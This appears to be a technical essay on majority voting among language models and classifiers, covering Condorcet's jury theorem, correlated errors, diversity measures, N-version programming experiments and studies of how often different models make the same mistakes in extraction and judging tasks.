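The Marquis de Condorcet published the first theorem about the accuracy of votes in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a group choosing between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p and that voters err independently. If p is above one half, adding voters two at a time (to keep the number odd) always makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

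With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

accuracy of the vote = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. The same reasoning gives the other figures.

| Accuracy of each member | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

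These gains depend on the models erring independently, so that one model's mistake on a letter makes another's no more likely. Errors can be correlated simply because some letters are harder than others. Suppose 80% of letters are clear and 20% are ambiguous, and each model is right on 95% of the clear letters but only 20% of the ambiguous ones, with independent errors within each group. Each model is then right 80% of the time overall, but a vote of three is right 81.5% of the time, rather than the 89.6% expected if errors were independent across all letters. Five models do slightly worse, at 81.1%. As more models are added, accuracy falls towards 80%, because a very large group is almost always right on the clear letters and almost always wrong on the ambiguous ones.

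Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the premises of independence and competence are in tension. In the example, the models err independently on any one ambiguous letter but do worse than chance. They do better than chance over all letters, but their errors are then no longer independent. In an earlier paper (2012), Dietrich and Spiekermann call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a revised theorem from premises they find more defensible. It concludes that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. That advantage is not guaranteed in general, since five models did worse than three in the example. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proved that when a randomly chosen, odd-sized subset of classifiers votes, any number of voters may give the lowest error, depending on how often various numbers of classifiers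 are wrong together.

Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that under one statistical model in which errors are equally correlated, the error rate never falls to zero, however many language models vote.

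### More than two possible answers

Condorcet's theorem fits a yes-or-no field, but a date or a dose has many possible wrong values. This helps the vote if the wrong members give different answers. With three independent members, each right 80% of the time, at least two are right on 89.6% of items, and the correct answer wins whatever the third returns. On another 9.6% of items, exactly one member is right. If the two wrong members give the same answer, that answer wins. If they differ, the result depends on how the software breaks the three-way tie.

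A simple rule is to give every tie to one member chosen in advance. With equally accurate members, that member is the right one in a third of these ties, which adds 3.2 points. Accuracy is therefore 89.6% if wrong answers always coincide and 92.8% if they always differ. If two wrong members give the same answer with probability c, the general formula is

accuracy of the vote = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²(1 − c)

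In extraction, c is probably well above zero. For example, a wrong tumour size is usually another measurement in the same report, and there may be only one or two of those.

When wrong answers scatter, a vote can help even if each member is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Three independent members that are each right 40% of the time reach 49.6% accuracy by voting if their wrong answers always differ, and five reach 71.5%, because two matching right answers are then enough to win.

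Voting between two models cannot improve on a single model. If they agree, the vote returns their shared answer, and if they disagree, it returns the answer of the model chosen to break ties, so the result is always that model's answer. Ties are rare in larger groups when there are few possible answers. Kohli's nine models tied on 0.4% to 1.1% of items with three possible answers.

On the example letter, a plurality vote gets the diagnosis, the date of surgery and the smoking status right, but the tumour size wrong. The three models return three different drug lists, so that field is a tie if each list counts as one answer. If ties go to Model A, the drug list is correct and the vote gets four of the five fields right, the same score as Model A alone.

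### The best and worst patterns of errors

How much voting improves accuracy depends on which items each member gets wrong, as well as how many. In this example, three members each extract one yes-or-no field from the same ten letters, and each gets six right. The table shows two ways of distributing the same number of mistakes.

| Letter | Best: A | B | C | Vote | Worst: A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
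| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 6 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 7 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 8 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 9 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Right | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

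The vote is right 90% of the time in the best pattern and 40% in the worst, compared with 64.8% when members err independently. In the best pattern, exactly two members are right whenever the vote is right, so every right answer in a winning vote is needed for the majority. In the worst pattern, all the members are right on four letters, one more than the majority needs, and only one member is right on each of the other six, so the vote gets those wrong.

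Kuncheva, Whitaker, Shipp and colleagues (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, named these arrangements the *pattern of success* and the *pattern of failure*. For an odd number M of members that all have error rate e, the limits are

lowest error of the vote = e − (1 − e)(M − 1)/(M + 1), or zero if this is negative

highest error of the vote = 2eM/(M + 1)

The range of possible accuracy for a vote narrows as its members become more accurate. A vote of three members that are each 90% accurate can be anywhere from 85% to 100% accurate. With many members, the vote's highest possible error rate approaches twice that of a single member.

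*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, an earlier conference paper by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, lists all 28 patterns of right and wrong answers that three members, each 60% accurate, can produce on ten items. The majority vote beat the 64.8% expected from independent members in 12 patterns, matched a single member's 60% in 11 and fell below 60% in five. Some patterns are far more likely than others, so these counts are not probabilities. The best pattern requires each member's mistakes to fall on items that the others get right more often than usual. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider such negatively correlated members very unlikely in real problems.

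### Measures of diversity

If the pattern of errors matters so much, it would be useful to have a number that summarises it. Researchers have proposed many, most of them calculated from scored examples. For a pair of members, let a be the share of items on which both are right, b the share on which only the first is right, c the share on which only the second is right, and d the share on which both are wrong. Three common measures are then

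disagreement = b + c

double fault = d

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc)

The *Q statistic* runs from −1 to 1. It is zero for independent members, positive when they tend to be right on the same items, and negative when they tend to be right on different ones. It has the same sign as the error correlation (the phi coefficient) and is at least as large in absolute value. For more than two members, researchers usually average a measure over all pairs.

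The table applies these measures to five arrangements of three members that are each 60% accurate. The last arrangement is another pattern from Kuncheva and colleagues' list of 28. In it, all three members are right on two letters and wrong on two others, and exactly two are right on each of the remaining six.

| Arrangement | Disagreement | Q | Double fault | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
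| Identical members | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Independent members | 0.48 | 0 | 0.16 | 64.8% |
| Best pattern | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Worst pattern | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Two right on six letters | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 80% |

The members in the worst pattern are more diverse than identical members by every measure, yet their vote is 20 points less accurate. The last two rows have the same values for all three measures, and even for a, b, c and d in every pair, but one vote is twice as accurate as the other. No measure built from pairs of members can distinguish these two rows, because they differ in how often all three members are right or wrong together.

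Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested how well ten diversity measures predict the gain from voting. They began with simulated teams of three, five or nine members, each right about 60% or 70% of the time on 1,000 items. For each of the six combinations of size and accuracy, they generated 315 teams, with roughly the same Q for every pair in a team. Under these conditions, all ten measures correlated strongly with the vote's gain over the best member, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 (ignoring sign).

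The relationship between diversity and the gain from voting weakened when pairs within a team could differ from one another. Kuncheva and Whitaker enumerated all 563 possible three-member teams in which each member is right on exactly 18 of 30 items. For nine of the ten diversity measures, the correlation with the gain from voting fell to about 0.5. It was 0.74 for *coincident failure diversity*, which takes account of more than pairs and is highest when no two members get the same item wrong.

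On real data, the diversity measures mostly failed to predict how much voting would help. Using 569 breast tissue samples, Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten measured features among three simple classifiers in every possible way for two sets of group sizes. This produced 14,700 teams, whose votes they tested on samples held back from training. The measures' correlations with a team's gain over its best member were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value. For double fault, the sign was the opposite of what one would expect, with more shared mistakes going with larger gains, perhaps because weaker teams had more errors left to remove. In a fourth experiment, with teams of nine on two other datasets, the relationships between diversity and accuracy were also mostly weak.

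Kuncheva and Whitaker point out that the gains in the breast tissue experiment were small and therefore hard to predict. They expect small gains in practical problems too, and someone choosing among good language models is likely to face similarly small differences. The classifiers were much simpler than language models, but the failure of pairwise measures in the enumerated teams does not depend on what kind of member produced the answers.

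Some later work is more favourable to diversity measures. Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, report that a model that accounts for diversity predicts the accuracy of a vote very well, even though earlier studies found no clear link for the measures alone. A vote's accuracy is easier to predict than its gain over its best member, since accurate members usually produce accurate votes. Shipp and Kuncheva had found that double fault and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread over the items both tracked a vote's accuracy reasonably well. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

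### Good and bad diversity

Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, explain why more disagreement can make a vote worse. Consider a yes-or-no field and an odd number of members. If the vote is right, its error is 0, and the members who disagree with it are exactly the ones who are wrong:

0 = share of members wrong − share disagreeing with the vote

If the vote is wrong, its error is 1, and the members who disagree with it are the ones who are right:

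1 = share of members wrong + share disagreeing with the vote

Averaging over all items gives

error of the vote = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

*Good diversity* is the disagreement among members on items where the vote is right, and *bad diversity* is the disagreement on items where it is wrong, both averaged over all items. Good diversity comes from members' mistakes that did not make the vote wrong, while bad diversity comes from correct answers that were outvoted.

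In the best pattern, one of the three members disagrees with a correct vote on nine of the ten letters. Good diversity is therefore 0.3, bad diversity is zero, and the vote's error is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the worst pattern, one member disagrees with an incorrect vote on six letters, so the error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The 80% pattern from the earlier table also has one dissenting member on six letters, but the vote is correct on all six, so the error is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The worst pattern and the 80% pattern have identical pairwise measures and the same amount of diversity, but the diversity is all bad in the worst pattern and all good in the 80% pattern.

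The formula extends to fields with many possible values if bad diversity counts only the dissenting members that are right. When the vote is wrong, a member that gives a different wrong answer neither helps nor hurts.

Small ensembles are at greater risk of an unlucky pattern of errors. Brown and Kuncheva drew ensembles at random from a pool of 2,000 very weak classifiers and compared their good and bad diversity. Some ensembles of three had much more good diversity than bad and others had much more bad than good, while ensembles of 1,001 were nearly all alike. Most extraction ensembles have only a few members, so a favourable result for one set of three models is weak evidence that another set will do well.

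Wood and colleagues place this result within a broader theory. For squared error and cross-entropy, with the combining rule that matches each, they prove that

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Diversity here means the expected ambiguity, in the form that suits each measure of error. More diversity lowers the error as long as bias and variance stay the same. Right-or-wrong scoring has no formula that relates error to bias, variance and diversity in this way. Wood and colleagues therefore define the *effect* of diversity as the average member's error rate minus the ensemble's. For a yes-or-no field, this equals good diversity minus bad diversity. They prove that the effect depends on the correct answer under every combining rule, not only voting.

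Two fields in the example letter illustrate this dependence. For the date of surgery, two models return the correct date, 3 March, and one returns 14 March. Voting selects 3 March, which lowers the error from the models' average of 1/3 to 0. For tumour size, two models return 22 mm and one returns the correct value, 17 mm. Voting selects 22 mm, which raises the error from the models' average of 2/3 to 1. Both splits are two to one, so the split alone doesn't determine whether voting reduces the error.

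Disagreement between an ensemble's members can still compensate for their lower individual accuracy. Wood and colleagues compared two ways of building ensembles of decision trees to recognise handwritten digits. *Bagging* trains each tree on a random resample of the data, and *random forests* also randomise the features each tree can use. The random forest was less accurate with few trees but overtook bagging as the number of trees grew, because the larger effect of diversity made up for the greater variability of its trees.

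### Comparing disagreement with error

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, looked for a condition under which a vote cannot do worse than its average member. They call an ensemble *competent* if narrow wins are at least as common as equally narrow losses. Formally, let W be the share of members that are wrong on a random item. Then for every t from 0 to 1/2,

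P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

For three members and a yes-or-no field, competence requires that the vote be right at least half the time and that two-to-one votes be right at least as often as they are wrong. When both conditions hold, good diversity is at least as large as bad diversity, so the vote is at least as accurate as the average member. The worst pattern fails the second condition because all six of its two-to-one votes are wrong. Theisen and colleagues checked competence on image, text and other classification tasks and found that it held in all of them. Checking it for a new ensemble requires scored examples.

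Competence guarantees that voting does no harm relative to the average member, but not that it does much good. To estimate the gain, Theisen and colleagues use the *disagreement-error ratio*, which is the rate at which two randomly chosen members disagree divided by the average member's error rate. They measure improvement as the fraction of the average member's errors that the vote removes. For a competent ensemble and K possible answers,

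ratio ≥ improvement ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × ratio − (3K − 4)/K

For a yes-or-no field, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1, but the upper limit is more useful in practice. Suppose three competent models have an average error of 20% and each pair disagrees on 12% of fields. Theisen and colleagues choose the two models independently, so a model is paired with itself a third of the time, which reduces the disagreement rate to 8%. The ratio is 8/20 = 0.4, so a vote can remove at most 40% of the average model's errors, leaving an error rate of at least 12%. Measuring disagreement requires no reference answers, so a small scored sample to estimate the average error is enough to show that the possible gain is limited.

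The bounds are loose when disagreement is high. Three independent members that are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no field have a ratio of 1.2. This guarantees that voting removes at least 20% of the errors, but voting actually removes 72% of them.

In tests, improvement rose almost linearly with the ratio. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two. Kuncheva and Whitaker found only weak correlations, but they were studying a different question. Theisen and colleagues divided disagreement by the error rate, measured the gain over the average member instead of the best, and varied classifier size so that the gains covered a wide range. Kuncheva and Whitaker tried to rank teams whose gains over their best member were all small.

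The results most relevant to language models came from 25 copies of BERT, trained from different random starting points and then fine-tuned on seven language tasks. The ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting helped little. The copies shared one design, so the average copy was probably almost as accurate as the best. Models from different developers can differ widely in accuracy, so a vote that makes 30% fewer errors than the average model may still make more errors than the best model alone.

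## How often different models make the same mistake

Voting removes most errors when the models fail independently, but few when they fail together. Software engineers studied how often separately built programs fail together decades before language models existed, and their explanation of why this happens also applies to models.

### Programs written separately

*N-version programming* means having several people or teams write the same program from one specification, running every version on each input and accepting the majority's output. Its expected reliability is based on the assumption that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to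 launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

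Programmers at different universities still made the same mistakes. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in versions from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in all 37 of those cases too.

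Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of any problem are harder than others. They also suggested that testing catches individual slips but leaves common misconceptions behind. They did not blame the specification, which researchers had already used and corrected in an earlier experiment. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

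Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that, for this one application, voting would be less reliable than the theory predicted, though it might still be useful.

### Why uneven difficulty makes errors coincide

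Uneven difficulty correlates errors, as the clear and ambiguous letters in the previous section showed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, expressed the effect in a formula. For each input, let θ be the share of all the programs people might write to the specification that fail on it. In extraction, θ is the share of models that get a particular field of a particular letter wrong. Two randomly chosen models both fail on that field with probability θ². Averaging over all fields gives

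chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If models failed independently, two of them would fail together at a rate equal to the square of the average failure rate. Randomly chosen models fail together at least that often, because the variance in failure rate across fields cannot be negative, and exactly that often only if every field is equally hard.

Suppose that each model gets 2% of easy fields wrong and 82% of hard ones, and that 90% of fields are easy. Each model then errs on 10% of all fields. The variance of θ, the probability that a model gets a given field wrong, is 0.0576, so two models both err on 6.8% of fields, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The table gives the resulting error rates for yes-or-no fields.

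| | Easy fields | Hard fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Vote of three | 0.1% | 91.4% | 9.25% |
| Vote of five | 0.01% | 95.6% | 9.6% |

If the models made errors independently, a vote of three would be wrong on 2.8% of fields and a vote of five on 0.9%. Voting removes nearly all the errors on easy fields, but these are less than a fifth of all errors, and voting adds errors on hard fields.

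Eckhardt and Lee proved that a majority vote fails less often, on average, than a single version picked at random if no input makes more than half of the possible versions fail. The vote is not guaranteed to fail less often than the best version. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on the share of versions that fail on each input and used invented figures to show how much uneven difficulty could matter. In one example, versions failed on an average of two in 10,000 inputs, and it took 17 of them to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, compared with the five needed if versions failed independently.

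Their result describes versions drawn at random from one population, so a particular pair may overlap less than independence predicts. Drawing from two populations can also help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to versions developed by different methods and shows that using such methods reduces simultaneous failures. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure rates of two kinds of model on each field, then

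chance that both fail = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is small or negative when different fields are hard for the two kinds of model. If a second kind of model also errs on 10% of fields, but a different tenth of the fields is hard for it, a model of the first kind and a model of the second will both err on only 0.36% of fields. Combining models from different developers therefore helps to the extent that different documents are hard for them.

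### Programs written by language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are tools that let a language model write and test code. They used the original specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems running various models. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

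Most of these failures came from two of the program's 15 conditions. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

Voting still helped on average, mainly by protecting against picking a very bad program. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and votes of three failed on an average of 131. One program failed 10,469 times, and the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. Since 27 programs never failed, no vote could beat the best single program.

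*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making the solutions in a vote differ. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five programming languages, using three prompting strategies. After discarding solutions that failed basic tests, the researchers measured the gain from voting as a percentage of the gain expected if failures were independent. It was 27% for three solutions from one model and 44% for three solutions from at least two models. Varying the prompting strategy mattered much less, raising the figure from 41% for a single strategy to 44% for a mixture.

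Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 with one solution to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 its better member reached alone. The least correlated pair achieved 59% of the possible gain with three solutions and 69% with five, so some combinations are much more useful than others.

A rough calculation gives a similar result for extraction. Poser and colleagues combined three models, each of which got about a tenth of 540 values wrong. If those errors had been independent, at least two models would have been wrong together on about 17 values, so the consensus would have had at most about 17 errors. It had 36, so by this estimate voting removed about half as many errors as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

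### Choosing the same wrong answer

For fields with many possible values, the result of a vote also depends on whether wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers coincide across more than 350 models. On the HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

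Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and even models with nothing in common might pick the most plausible one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that more accurate models may choose them more often.

The mistakes of more accurate models coincided more often. On HELM, the researchers' statistical model predicts 60% agreement for two language models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared developer adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, a shared developer adds seven and a shared basic architecture adds eight. One explanation for the effect of accuracy, which Knight and Leveson gave for tested programs, is that better models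 make fewer random slips, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from common misconceptions.

Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The accuracy of a vote, however, usually depends more on how often models are wrong on the same question than on how often their wrong answers match. By the formula from the previous section, a vote among three independent models, each right 80% of the time, is 91.7% accurate if two wrong answers have a 33% chance of matching and 90.9% accurate if they have a 60% chance. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how common such questions are.

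Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of overlap in one measure, *CAPA* (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracies as these two and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than such independent models, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike. If a service doesn't return probabilities, the user can give the chosen answer a probability of 1.

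For example, if two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and are both wrong on 12% of them, their error correlation is 0.50 whether or not they give the same wrong answers. CAPA, however, depends on how often their wrong answers match.

| Same answer when both are wrong | Error correlation | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 60% of the time | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Never | 0.50 | 0.19 |

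When two models both get a yes-or-no field wrong, their answers always match, so error correlation is enough to measure how often they make the same mistake. For dates and drug names, two wrong answers can differ, so CAPA is more informative because it takes into account whether they match. Goel and colleagues found that, by this measure too, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

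### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Error correlation determines the effective number of votes. For k members with an average error correlation of r,

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This is another form of the variance formula for averaged numbers. The share of the k members that are wrong varies from item to item as much as it would with this smaller number of independent members.

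Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, their average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five judges provide 1.96 on average. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. The judges gave the same label on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, so they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 pairs.

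Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with its best single judge on four sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits a story) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
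| RewardBench (which of two answers is better) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel matched its best judge on MNLI, where the difference of 0.2 points is within noise, and scored 2.5 to 6.5 points lower than the best judge on the other three tasks. Kohli identified the best judge from the same items used to score it, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but probably not by enough to explain those gaps. On MNLI, the panel did beat the judges' mean accuracy of 67.5%. The effective number of votes doesn't predict accuracy by itself, since the panel had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, where it was most accurate.

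Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Kohli also tested whether difficulty explains the overlap, measuring difficulty by how much the 100 people who labeled each pair of sentences disagreed. This measure explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on MNLI and the accuracy expected from independent judges. The result does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because their θ is the failure rate among the models, and a pair can be hard for models even when people agree on its label.

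These tasks offer two or three fixed answers and none involves finding a value in a document, so errors in extraction may overlap more or less than they did here. On all three sentence tasks, the correct answer is the one most of the 100 people chose, so models that share a defensible minority reading are all counted as wrong. Contested labels don't fully explain the overlap, though. On the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67, and on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on such a poll, it was 1.99.

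### Models from different developers

In Kohli's study, choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even when a different developer's model does lower the correlation, the number of shared errors may hardly change. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for two models with error rates e₁ and e₂:

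chance that both err = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

One study trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

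The formula shows how this can happen. If two models each err on 10% of fields, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3% of fields. But if one of them errs on 15% of fields instead, their shared errors rise to 4.3% even at the lower correlation. Anyone choosing models for low correlation therefore has to consider their accuracy too.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

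In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote was much more accurate than the average model, which scored 74.6%, and only four of the 15 models beat the vote. Some models scored as low as 57.7%, which is a disadvantage when every model's vote counts equally. But weak models alone cannot explain why the vote did not do better, because the same 15 models would have voted correctly about 99% of the time if their errors had been independent.

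Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models choosing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so they overstate what the figure means when they conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that voting cannot recover them.

The models' answers clustered more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to those of another Claude model. However, the comparison counts shared correct answers as agreement, so two strong models would look similar even if their errors were unrelated.

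The causes of shared mistakes are easier to see in the questions that nearly every model failed. Among the ten hardest, two required a government resolution that the models had not received. One depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, one was ambiguous, and one had a flaw in its answer options. In two others the correct answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option.

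### Causes of shared errors in extraction

Some shared extraction mistakes start before any model reads the document. If the software that turns a scanned page into text reads "17 mm" as "11 mm", every model that receives this text is likely to return 11, and adding more models that use the same text cannot recover the lost digit. A model that reads the page image might get it right, although a smudge that caused the software's error could cause the same error in that model.

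An ambiguous field definition can also lead several models to the same wrong value. In the example letter, two of the three models took "tumour size" to mean the whole lesion. Models may agree on a reading that the person who wrote the schema did not intend. Adding more votes would then reinforce that reading, and the remedy is to change the definition. A vague boundary between "no" and "not documented" could cause the same problem. That boundary accounted for most of the disagreement in Murin's yes-or-no fields.

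Users also tend to send every model the same prompt. Kohli and Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt had little effect on how far errors overlapped, but none of their variations corrected a mistaken instruction. Suppose a prompt tells the models to use the date at the top of a letter as the date of surgery. If the letter is dated 14 March and the surgery was on 3 March, any model that follows the instruction will return 14 March. Rewording the instruction would help only if it changed which date the models were told to use.

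Misleading neighbouring values are harder to remove because they are part of the document. Besides the second tumour measurement, the letter contains a second full date and a drug the patient has stopped taking, and several models could extract either one by mistake.

Models may also make the same mistake when information is missing. The Colombian models tended to choose a concrete option over "none", and a model doing extraction can similarly fill a field that should be null. If several models do this, a vote will fill the field too.

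Finally, some apparent shared errors are caused by mistakes in the reference. If the reference value is wrong, every model that reads the document correctly counts as wrong, which raises the measured error correlation. Fields where every model counts as wrong, measured by the all-wrong rate, are therefore a good place to look for mistakes in the reference.

### Documents written to mislead

The error rates in this section are averages over ordinary documents, questions or programs. They are a poor guide to how often models misread a document written to mislead them. Inputs made to mislead one model often mislead others, including models the attacker never tried. In the worked example of easy and hard fields, a vote of three is wrong on about 9% of all fields but on 91% of the hard ones, and an attacker will try to produce hard ones. An ensemble that halves the errors on ordinary invoices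 may therefore give little protection against a supplier who designs an invoice to mislead it.

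## Choosing the members and weighting their votes

Language models make many of the same errors, so which models are in an ensemble usually matters more than how many. Building one means deciding whether to use several models or sample one repeatedly, which models to include, and whether to weight their votes equally.

### Repeated samples of one model

*Self-consistency* is the best-known way to combine repeated samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for problems that need reasoning. The model answers each question many times, writing out its reasoning before each answer, and the software picks the most common final answer. The idea is that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong ones. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM 540B solved 74.4%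 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 56.5% for a single answer at temperature 0. The much weaker UL2 improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

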